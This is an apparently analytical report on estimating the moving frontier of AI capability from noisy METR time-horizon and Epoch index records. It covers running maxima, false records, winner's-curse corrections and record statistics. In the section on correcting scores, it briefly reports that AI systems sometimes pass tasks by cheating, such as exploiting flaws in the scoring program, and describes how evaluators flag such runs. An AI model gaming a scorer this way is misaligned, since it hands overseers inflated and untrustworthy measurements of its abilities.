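# Estimating a Moving Frontier from Sparse, Noisy Records

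## What a frontier is and what can go wrong in measuring it

In work on AI progress, the frontier is the best performance available at a given date. People who track AI borrowed the term from economics, where it means the most output a firm could get from a given amount of labour and capital. The AI frontier rises as developers release stronger systems. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they must estimate it from a few dozen imperfect test scores. The same problem arises for anyone estimating an extreme from a handful of rough measurements, such as the highest flood a river can produce or the fastest possible 100 metres.

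### Three things one line can stand for

A typical chart of AI progress plots scores against release dates and draws a line along the top. Readers can interpret that line as any of three different quantities. Suppose a system has true ability *a* and testers give it a score *y* = *a* + *e*, where *e* is the error.

The best score on record is the highest *y* among the systems tested so far. It can be read from the list of scores without statistics. Plotted over time, it is the running maximum.

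The frontier is the highest *a* among all the systems released so far, tested or not. Nobody can observe *a* directly, so an estimate of the frontier has to allow for errors in the scores. The best score on record tends to overestimate the frontier, because luck probably helped the top-scoring system.

The ceiling is the highest ability that any developer could have reached at a given date with the knowledge, money and chips that existed then. One way to make this precise is to treat the abilities of a period's systems as draws from a distribution whose upper endpoint is the ceiling. The frontier can lie well below the ceiling but never above it. Data cover only the systems that were built, so estimating the ceiling requires an assumption about how far, and how often, developers fall short of it.

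Even the systems that developers did build are only partly visible. METR (2026), the research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, dated its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and judged it a substantial step above the company's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic released it on 9 November. For at least 47 days, then, Anthropic had a capability that no chart of released systems could show. Outsiders with more access cannot always publish what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

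### The two series

To measure an AI system's time horizon, METR gives it software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, estimates how long a skilled human needs for each, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines this formally. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that the system solves a task that takes a human time *t*, and assume that *p* falls as *t* grows. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p*(*t*) equals one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone. Charts show horizons on a logarithmic axis, where steady doubling makes a straight line, but equal steps on that axis need not be equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes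 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian had only 26 systems and 228 tasks. The intervals are wide, especially at the top, which is the part that matters for the frontier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023, that interval spans about sixteen months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, and METR (2026) had warned in January that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

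The other series has no natural unit. By June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had combined 41 benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. This is possible because many systems have taken several of the same tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences are meaningful. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the METR horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that the fit does not use release dates. The method therefore does not itself produce the steady rise.

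Epoch AI has scored more than 220 systems. Only 13 of them have set a record since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This report uses those 13 as its worked example.

| Release date | System | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 |
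| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | fixed by the scale |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 |
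| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 |

Epoch estimates the rise at 14 points a year. The interval for o1 is 2.8 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at that rate.

### From release to chart

A system enters the record only if someone decides to test it, so the first source of error is missing releases. On its chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tells readers not to treat its list as complete, because its capacity is limited. In August 2026 that list still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, whose Pro version had set an ECI record in April. Conversely, Epoch's table has no row among the April releases for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR did score. Leaving a system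 out can lower the best score on record but never raise it. Testers have also sometimes scored a different version from the one named on the label. Alexander Barry, who has worked on METR's estimates, noted that the horizon for Mythos Preview came from an early pre-release version that seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched.

The next step is the test itself, which adds noise. METR's staff connect the system to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and run it six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. Results vary somewhat even when the same system repeats the same tasks. When METR moved five systems to new testing software but kept the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164 and o3 from 94 to 78. The choice of tasks is a larger source of noise. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated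 that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of 2 in both directions.

The human times are rough as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. These guesses supply the lengths of 29% of the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the intervals widened by only 14%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. That makes sense because multiplying all the horizons by one number shifts the line up or down a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

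People then correct the scores. A system can pass a task by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide which to re-score. Missing a cheating run or rejecting an honest one produces a gross error, and a single large error can distort a running maximum for years. Contamination, where a system has seen the test questions in training, is harder to settle. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop merely reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The analysis can also contain mistakes. Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve-fitting wrongly included a penalty term. Removing it cut the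 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the mistake had made the trend look too steep at its most recent end.

Epoch also worries that developers can choose which of their own systems' scores to publish. To reduce the effect of this selection, it runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards.

The last source of error is a change of instrument. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so anyone who follows the frontier for long has to replace the test. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53 others and re-scored 14 of its 33 systems. The systems themselves had not changed, but GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a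 slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things. Even with the larger suite, METR now regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented another update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The ECI changes less visibly, because Epoch refits all the scores together when new results arrive, and a system's value can shift without a new test of that system.

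### Bias, variance and intervals

If METR measured the same system many times, drawing a fresh set of tasks each time, the estimates would vary. Their variance is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, in the same units as the estimates. Bias is the difference between that mean and the true value. Using more tasks reduces the variance but not a bias that every repetition shares.

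The highest of several noisy scores tends to overestimate the highest true ability. Among systems released by the end of July 2026, the four highest ECI scores belong to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they lie within 1.5 points of one another. Epoch's intervals imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for each score. If all four systems had the same true ability and independent errors, the highest score would exceed that ability by about 1.9 points on average, or about seven weeks of progress. The errors are probably not independent, because the four systems share many benchmarks, and this would make the bias smaller.

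A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. Intervals usually come from quantiles. METR uses a procedure called the bootstrap. It repeatedly resamples its task families, tasks and attempts at random, recomputes the horizon each time, and takes as the interval's endpoints the quantiles that cut off the extreme results at both ends.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The 95% describes the procedure, and any one interval either contains the true value or misses it. A 95% credible interval has a more natural interpretation. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The resulting interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the prior and the data.

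Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value, and it can be calculated for both confidence and credible intervals. Suppose an analyst expects a new system to be at 160 points based on the past trend, with a standard deviation of 2, and the test also has a standard deviation of 2. The system scores 162. The 90% confidence interval is 162 ± 3.3. The 90% credible interval is 161 ± 2.3, which is narrower and closer to the trend. Over many systems that scatter around the trend in this way, the credible interval contains the true value 90% of the time. For a system whose true ability is 164, it does so only 63% of the time. People watch a frontier to catch unusually large jumps, so good average coverage offers little reassurance here.

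### Honest intervals

Statisticians call this stricter requirement honesty. In *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression* (1989), Ker-Chau Li required coverage to reach the stated level, in large samples, for the worst curve that the assumptions allow. Let *F* be the set of all trends the analyst is willing to consider. A 95% interval is honest over *F* if its smallest coverage across the trends in *F* is at least 95%. A method can be honest over one set and fail badly over a slightly larger one.

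In an invented example, testers measure a frontier every six months for two years, producing five scores, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. An analyst fits a straight line by least squares to estimate the frontier at the last date. The estimate is a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The squares of the weights add up to 0.6, so the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) is √0.6, or 0.77 points. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.5 points. If the frontier is exactly straight, this interval contains its true value 95% of the time.

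If the frontier's pace instead rises smoothly from 10 points a year to 18, still averaging 14, the frontier sits 2, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2 points above a straight line of slope 14 at the five dates. Applying the weights to these numbers gives 1, but the true value at the last date is 2, so the fitted line is 1 point too low there on average. Coverage drops to 75%. With four scores at each date, the standard error halves but the 1-point bias stays, so coverage falls further, to 27%.

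Armstrong and Kolesár show how to correct such intervals in *Optimal Inference in a Class of Regression Models* (2018) and *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2020). The analyst first sets a limit on how much the trend may bend, for instance by assuming that its pace changes by no more than 4 points a year from one year to the next. Under that limit, the line's bias at the last date is at most 1 point, or 1.29 standard errors. The multiplier then rises from 1.96 to 2.94, the 95% quantile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 1.29 and standard deviation 1. The interval widens from ±1.5 to ±2.3 points and covers the true value at least 95% of the time for every trend within the limit. The analyst could also fit only the latest points, which reduces the bias but raises the variance. If the points are chosen to minimise the worst-case mean squared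 error (squared bias plus variance), Armstrong and Kolesár find that a multiplier of 2.18 is enough in the most common setting.

The limit on how much the trend can bend has to come from outside the data, and people can disagree about it. Armstrong and Kolesár's 2018 results imply that, for assumptions of this type, no method can use the data to choose the limit, report much shorter intervals when the trend happens to be smooth, and still keep its coverage over the whole set of allowed trends. An analyst who fits a straight line and reports the usual interval has also chosen a limit, of zero.

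## The running maximum and the damage one wrong score does

The running maximum keeps the highest score seen so far and ignores the rest. If developers release system *i* on date *tᵢ* and testers give it the score *yᵢ*, the running maximum on date *t* is

*M*(*t*) = max { *yᵢ* : *tᵢ* ≤ *t* }.

On a chart, the running maximum is a staircase with one step up for each record. Its advantages are that it requires no assumption about the shape of the trend, anyone with the list of scores can reproduce it, and, like the frontier itself, it never falls, but each step depends on a single score.

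### Why errors do not cancel

In an average, an error of 5 points too high and another of 5 points too low cancel out. In a running maximum, the low score does not set a record and has no further effect, while the high score becomes the record and remains so until a later system beats it.

A score that is too low can do only limited harm. Suppose testers had wrongly recorded a score of zero for o1. The running maximum would have stayed at o1-mini's 136.64 when it should have risen to 142.67. DeepSeek-R1 would have lifted it to 139.72 after 34 days, and o3-mini to 141.49 eleven days later. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have corrected it by the end of March 2025. Losing any of the other 12 records in the worked series would open a smaller gap.

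High errors have no such limit. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of wrong data that can push it arbitrarily far off. For the highest of *n* scores it is 1/*n*, because one wrong score can raise the maximum by any amount. That is less than half a percent in Epoch AI's table of more than 220 systems, compared with about half for the median. The maximum can be pushed arbitrarily far down only if every score in the table is wrong.

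A false record lasts about as long as the frontier takes to reach it. If the record is *E* points above the frontier and the frontier rises *r* points a year, it lasts about *E*/*r* years. The error therefore disappears quickly when the frontier moves fast, but may never disappear if the frontier hardly moves.

### One false record in the worked series

A least-squares line through the worked series, the 13 ECI records from September 2024 to June 2026, rises by 14.2 points a year. The scores are the ones Epoch AI had stored on 1 September 2026. Epoch changed its method in November 2026, so the index may now show somewhat different values for the same 13 systems. Barry (2026) explained in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new formula never reaches exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch enters a perfect benchmark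 score as 99.9%, according to its *Methodology*. Within weeks of the change, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max on 24 September 2025. Epoch scored it at 143.82, well behind the leaders, with a lopsided 90% interval from 140.52 to 157.77. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released five days later, is 3 points wide. If a clerk had copied the interval's upper bound instead of the score, Qwen3-Max would have been listed at 157.77.

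| From | True running maximum | With the false score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Sep 2025 | 150.00 | 157.77 | 7.77 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 157.77 | 7.48 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 157.77 | 4.71 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 157.77 | 2.70 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 157.77 | 1.55 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 158.55 | 0 |

Qwen3-Max would have held the record for 162 days, until GPT-5.4 Pro, and the four true records set by GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex would have disappeared. Over that period the running maximum would have been 4.4 points too high on average, equivalent to nearly four months of progress. The copying error would have given Alibaba the second-longest lead on the index, behind GPT-4's of roughly a year and ahead of o1's, which Epoch AI puts at a little over three months.

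The false score distorts the trend more than it distorts the staircase. At the end of 2025, an analyst with the correct data would have fitted a line through nine records and found a slope of 13.1 points a year, with a projection of 168.0 for the end of 2026. With the false score, the analyst would have had seven records, a slope of 17.3 and a projection of 176.4. The projections differ by 8.4 points, or about seven months of progress.

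Most of this damage comes from the true records that the false one displaces. Adding the false point to all nine true records would have given a slope of 14.2. The slope rises further, to 17.3, because GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro no longer count as records. A line fitted only to records therefore leaves out scores that would have lowered the slope and counted as evidence against the false one.

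The faulty line would not have looked bad. It accounts for 91% of the variance in its seven points, compared with 96% for the correct line. Its ordinary 95% interval for the slope, about 17.3 ± 6.4, includes 14.2 but is nearly three times as wide as the interval from the correct data. The error shrinks as real records arrive. With the false score still in the table in June 2026, the slope would have been 14.8 instead of 14.2. A single bad point can strongly affect a least-squares fit, though some other fitting methods resist it.

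On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. For that day, the correct line from the end of 2025 gives 166.2 and the faulty one gives 173.9. The scale may have shifted a little in between, but the faulty line was clearly closer. This was luck, because progress sped up in the autumn of 2026 and a copying slip from the previous September could not have contained any information about that. One successful forecast is therefore little evidence that the method behind it is sound.

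### False records that lasted

On 13 September 1922, an observer at El Azizia, Libya, recorded a temperature of 58 °C. For 90 years it counted as the highest air temperature ever measured on Earth. *World Meteorological Organization Assessment of the Purported World Record 58°C Temperature Extreme at El Azizia, Libya* (El Fadli et al., 2013) found that a new and inexperienced observer had probably misread an unsuitable thermometer, and that the reading was perhaps 7 °C too high. It didn't match readings from nearby stations or later ones from the same site. The World Meteorological Organization withdrew the record in September 2012.

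The highest temperature on Earth barely changes from decade to decade, so *E*/*r* was enormous and no correct reading exceeded the false one. The record then passed to a reading of 56.7 °C taken in Death Valley, California, in July 1913. Burt, a weather historian who had served on the panel, has since argued that this reading is probably wrong too. Removing an error promotes the next-highest value, which may also be high partly because of an error.

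A few doubtful values can also change the apparent shape of a trend. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, took the highest national life expectancy for women in each year from 1840 to 2000. It rose by almost three months per year, from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan, and a straight line accounted for 99% of the variance. Many people read this as a reason to expect the same pace in future.

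In *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, Vallin and Meslé (2009) reviewed the sources, removed data they considered unreliable, much of it early, and extended the series back into the eighteenth century. They interpreted the result as several straight segments with different slopes, and linked the changes in slope to stages in the fight against infectious disease and later against heart disease.

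The weak early data matter so much because the series keeps only the highest life expectancy reported each year. A country that fails to register some of its infant deaths reports a value that is too high, and if that value is the year's highest, good records from a dozen other countries do not offset the error. Oeppen and Vaupel's main finding, a long rise with no sign of a limit, still holds after the correction, but the rise no longer has the constant pace that made the line so tempting to extend.

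Corrections come faster in AI. Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of the post in which OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. One benchmark score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m. on 3 September 2026, 78% by 5:17 p.m., and 83% the next day. Astra's own result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, went from 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published post. OpenAI said adjustments between draft and final version are normal because it verifies results before publication. The Arc Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, got 99.9% in its own test under particular conditions, so the record was real. But anyone who copied the Fable 5.1 score in the first few hours recorded a number almost 5 points above the one OpenAI settled on, and a running maximum has no mechanism for detecting that error.

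METR has also had to correct horizons it had already published. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard unpublished mathematics problems, the errors were in the test itself. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, according to the 12 June changelog entry in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). All earlier FrontierMath records therefore come from a different version of the test.

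These errors mostly lowered scores, since a system that answers correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose on the corrected version while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Errors that lower scores drop out of a running maximum only if they affect some systems and not others. These affected all the systems, so the best score on record was also too low.

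### Luck alone

Suppose now that the scores contain noise but no mistakes. Let *n* systems have the same true ability *a*, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. The highest score is below *a* + *x*σ only if all *n* scores are, which has probability Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For ten systems, the highest score is on average 1.54σ above *a*. It is below *a* only if all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

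The usual 95% interval also covers the truth less often than it should when it is centered on the top score. The interval is the score plus or minus 1.96σ, so it misses when the top score is more than 1.96σ too high. Each system's score avoids an error that large with probability 0.975, and all ten do so with probability 0.975¹⁰, or 0.78. (The interval could also miss because all ten scores are far too low, but the chance of that is negligible.) With 30 systems, coverage is 47%. In almost every miss, the whole interval lies above the truth.

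| Equally able systems | Average excess of the top score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Multiplier at which all the systems' intervals hold at once 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 95% | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 90% | 2.49 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 78% | 2.80 |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 47% | 3.14 |

The row for two systems is correct. With only two, the extra misses above exactly offset the misses eliminated below.

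For recent leaders on the ECI, σ is about 1.8 points, so ten equal systems would inflate the record by 2.8 points, or ten weeks of progress. Ten is probably too many for AI, because the frontier rises more than a point a month and a system from three months ago is usually too far behind to set the record. The four near-equal leaders of July 2026 are a more realistic case. A clear lead also removes most of the bias. With two systems, the record's average excess over the better one's true ability falls from 0.56σ when they are equal to 0.05σ when one is 2σ better.

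A constant bias would shift the trend line up without changing its slope, but the noise in the worked series has grown. The interval for o1 implies a σ of 0.85 points, and the one for Claude Fable 5 implies 1.95. If four equal systems had competed on each date, the bias would have risen from 0.9 points to 2.0 in eighteen months, adding about 0.8 points a year to the slope. This is an upper estimate, because some of the added uncertainty comes from recent systems being further from the two systems that fix the scale. Recent systems share that part of the error, so it doesn't affect which of them scores highest.

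### Correcting for the winner's luck

Economists call this bias the winner's curse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, worked out how to remove it from estimates of the true quality of whichever option performed best. They had randomised trials and investment strategies in mind.

Their conditional method uses the fact that the winner's score had to beat the runner-up's. Given that, and if errors are independent, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true ability at which the observed score would be the median of this truncated distribution. The abilities that would put the observed score at the 2.5% and 97.5% points are the ends of a 95% interval, which contains the true ability 95% of the time whichever option wins.

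Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 points against GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71, with a σ of 1.95. Its corrected estimate is 159.6, which is 2.9 points below its score and also below the runner-up's. The interval runs from 144.0 to 165.9. The lower end is just under the March 2025 record and is implausibly low for Claude Fable 5. The interval extends that far because a narrow win is weak evidence and the conditional method includes very low values to keep its guarantee.

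The projection method is much simpler. The analyst widens the intervals for all the candidates until there is a 95% probability that every one contains its true value. The winner's interval then has at least a 95% probability of containing its true value, because it is one of them. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80 for ten systems and to 3.14 for 30, which makes the intervals 43% and 60% wider. The method widens them this much even when one system is far ahead and no correction is necessary.

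The hybrid method first limits the true value to a very wide projection interval (99.5% in the simulations), then applies the conditional calculation. This rules out the absurd values in the tail, but the hybrid interval guarantees coverage only on average over the possible winners, not for each one.

Andrews and colleagues tested this on data from a fundraising experiment by Karlan and List. A charity had sent about 50,000 past donors either a standard letter or one of 36 versions offering to match their gift. The best version raised $1.52 per letter. The economists drew 10,000 new samples from the data and, in each one, compared the best letter's average with the same letter's average in the original data. Of the 37 letters, 31 had the highest average in at least one sample. That highest average was too high in nearly every sample, typically by 61 cents.

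| Method | Coverage in the simulations | Median length in the simulations | 95% interval for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 92% | $1.88 | 158.6–166.3 |
| Projection | 100% | $3.08 | 157.0–168.0 |
| Conditional | 97% | $5.91 | 144.0–165.9 |
| Hybrid | 97% | $2.56 | 155.7–166.0 |

The intervals in the last column assume independent normal errors, and the projection and hybrid intervals also assume ten candidates. In the simulations the hybrid interval is 36% longer than the usual one, which seems acceptable. For Claude Fable 5 it is about a third longer, and nearly all of the extra length is at the lower end.

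*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extended the correction from the top entry to whole league tables, where estimates for the highest-ranked entries are too high and those for the lowest-ranked are too low. An AI leaderboard is one such table.

The system with the highest score may not be the best one, so the frontier is at least as high as the winner's true ability. The lower end of a corrected interval for the winner is therefore a valid lower limit for the frontier, but the upper end of a conditional or hybrid interval is not a valid upper limit. Projection does give a valid upper limit for the best tested system, because if all the intervals hold at once, no tested system can be above the highest of their upper ends. That limit can be unhelpful, though. In October 2025, the highest upper end in Epoch's table belonged to Qwen3-Max, whose score was more than 6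 points below the record.

None of these corrections protects against a gross error, because they all assume that the errors are normal with a known σ. Suppose the table had shown the false score of 157.77 with a σ of 1 point, which was typical for leading systems that autumn. Qwen3-Max would have led GPT-5 by almost eight standard deviations. The conditional method shrinks narrow leads but barely changes wide ones, so it would have returned a score close to 157.77, with a short interval around it. An analyst also could not simply have thrown out any lead that looked too big. The false lead was 7.8 points, and o1 had a real lead of 6.0 points over the previous record when OpenAI released it in December 2024.

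## What record statistics say about when records fall and by how much

To judge whether a lead is too big to be real, an analyst needs to know how often records fall and how much they usually fall by. Statisticians have studied both questions since the 1950s, mostly for weather and sport. They start from the case where there is no underlying improvement.

### Records without progress

Suppose every score is an independent draw from one continuous distribution that never changes. The *n*th score is a record if it is the highest of the first *n*. Each of those *n* scores has the same chance of being the highest, so the chance that the last one is a record is 1/*n*, whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records in *n* draws is therefore

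1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*,

which is close to ln *n* + 0.577. Glick (1978), in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, put it at 5.19 for 100 draws, 7.49 for 1,000 and 14.39 for a million, and noticed that most people, mathematicians included, guess far more.

The record events are also independent of one another, a result associated with Alfred Rényi. Whether the tenth draw is a record depends only on its rank among the ten. The order of the first nine determines where the earlier records fell, but it carries no information about that rank. Independence makes the spread of the number of records easy to calculate. For 100 draws, the standard deviation is 1.9 and the probability of ten or more records is below 5%.

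Records also last longer and longer. If a draw sets a record at position *n*, the chance that it still stands at position *m* is *n*/*m*, because it stands only if the highest of the first *m* draws is among the first *n*. A record set on the 50th draw has a 50% chance of still standing at the 100th. In the long run, each record's position is about *e* (2.7) times that of the one before it.

Glick checked the theory against 65 years of Vancouver rainfall. He counted record highs and record lows in the series for each of the 12 months, reading each series both forwards and backwards, which gave 48 sequences. They averaged 4.77 records each, compared with a theoretical value of 4.76. In the 1950s, two British statisticians, Foster and Stuart, pointed out that records fell much more often at the national athletics championships than in Oxford's annual rainfall, and they turned the comparison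 into a formal test. However, a falling record is weak evidence of improvement by itself. According to *Statistics of records*, athletic records go on improving even if athletes' ability stays constant, and real improvement shows up in only 20–50% of the disciplines with world records.

### The worked series against the no-progress case

Epoch AI's table lists 122 releases between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, the dates of the first and last records in the worked series. There were 13 records in that period. Without progress, the expected number would be 5.4, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and the chance of 13 or more would be about 1 in 1,300.

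The window ends on a record, which makes the count look slightly high. Another 20 releases had followed by 13 August without a new record, but including them raises the expected number of records only to 5.5. The order assigned to same-day releases affects the count more. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day, and both beat every earlier score. The count is 13 if each day's best system is placed first and 18 if it is placed last.

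Most of the evidence of progress in the record count comes from the second half of the series. The first 61 releases, up to July 2025, produced five records, close to the 4.7 expected without progress. The count alone therefore showed no sign of progress over those ten months, although the best score rose by 11 points. The next 61 releases produced eight records, against an expected 0.7. Without progress, the probability of eight or more is less than one in a million. The count ignores the size of each step, and it becomes useful only once the rate of records expected without progress is low enough for ordinary progress to be detectable.

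The table mixes flagship systems with small, cheap ones that could never have set a record. Six of its first nine entries are different sizes of one Alibaba coding system, released on the same day. The probabilities above are therefore not exact. They would still hold if large and small systems arrived in random order, because all the scores would then come from one mixed distribution. But developers release systems in families, so GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are not three independent draws, and the share of flagships may change over time. A rising share produces extra records even if flagships aren't improving. Even so, the mix alone cannot explain the second half. If the number of serious attempts grows by some factor, the expected number of new records is roughly the logarithm of that factor, so eight records would have required almost 3,000 times as many flagships.

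### Steady progress

The simplest way to add progress is to shift the whole distribution up by a fixed amount *c* with each draw. Ballerini and Resnick introduced this linear drift model in the 1980s for sports records in an improving population. They proved that the record rate settles at a positive constant, instead of falling towards zero, as long as the scatter around the trend has a finite mean. In practice, a new release then has to beat only recent ones, because the older ones were drawn from much lower distributions.

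One distribution gives an exact formula, which Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, use as their main example. The Gumbel distribution is a skewed bell curve with a long upper tail, and its distribution function is *F*(*y*) = exp(−e^(−*y*)). Moving it down by *a* is the same as raising *F* to the power e^(−*a*). A rival from *i* releases ago, whose distribution lies *ic* lower, therefore counts as only e^(−*ic*) of a current rival. Adding up the rivals, and remembering that the chance of beating *m* equal rivals is 1/(1 + *m*), gives the chance that release *n* is a record:

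*pₙ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*) + e^(−2*c*) + … + e^(−(*n*−1)*c*)) = (1 − e^(−*c*)) / (1 − e^(−*nc*)).

With *c* = 0 this is 1/*n* again. For a long series it approaches 1 − e^(−*c*).

The worked series rises by 14.2 points a year and Epoch AI's table has about 70 releases a year, so the drift is 0.2 points per release. As a rough measure of scatter, the 34 systems that did not set a record between January and 9 June 2026 were typically 9 points below the record at the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution with that standard deviation, 5% of releases set a record in the long run. This rate depends heavily on the distribution's shape. If the scatter is uniform, meaning spread evenly over a fixed range with a hard upper edge, the rate is about 14% for the same drift and standard deviation.

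| Expected number of records | First 61 releases | Last 61 releases | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 4.7 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Steady drift, Gumbel scatter | 6.5 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| Steady drift, uniform scatter | 10.3 | 8.4 | 18.7 |
| Random walk without drift | 8.8 | 3.7 | 12.5 |
| Actual records | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The actual total lies between the totals from the two drift models, but neither model fits both halves. The Gumbel model gives too few records in the second half, and the uniform model gives too many in the first. The models differ because, as Franke and colleagues explain, drift has less effect when the distribution has a broad upper tail. One exceptionally high early score can then remain the record for a long time, even as the average rises. When scores have a hard upper limit, no record can be far above the scores that follow, so even a small drift soon produces a new one.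 If the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, drift eventually stops mattering. Converting a record count into a rate of progress therefore requires knowing how the scores are distributed near the top.

Franke and colleagues also simulated several other distributions and found that, under drift, a record tends to be less likely just after another record than it would be if records were independent. Records remain independent under drift only for the Gumbel distribution, and *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011) examines how independence fails for the others.

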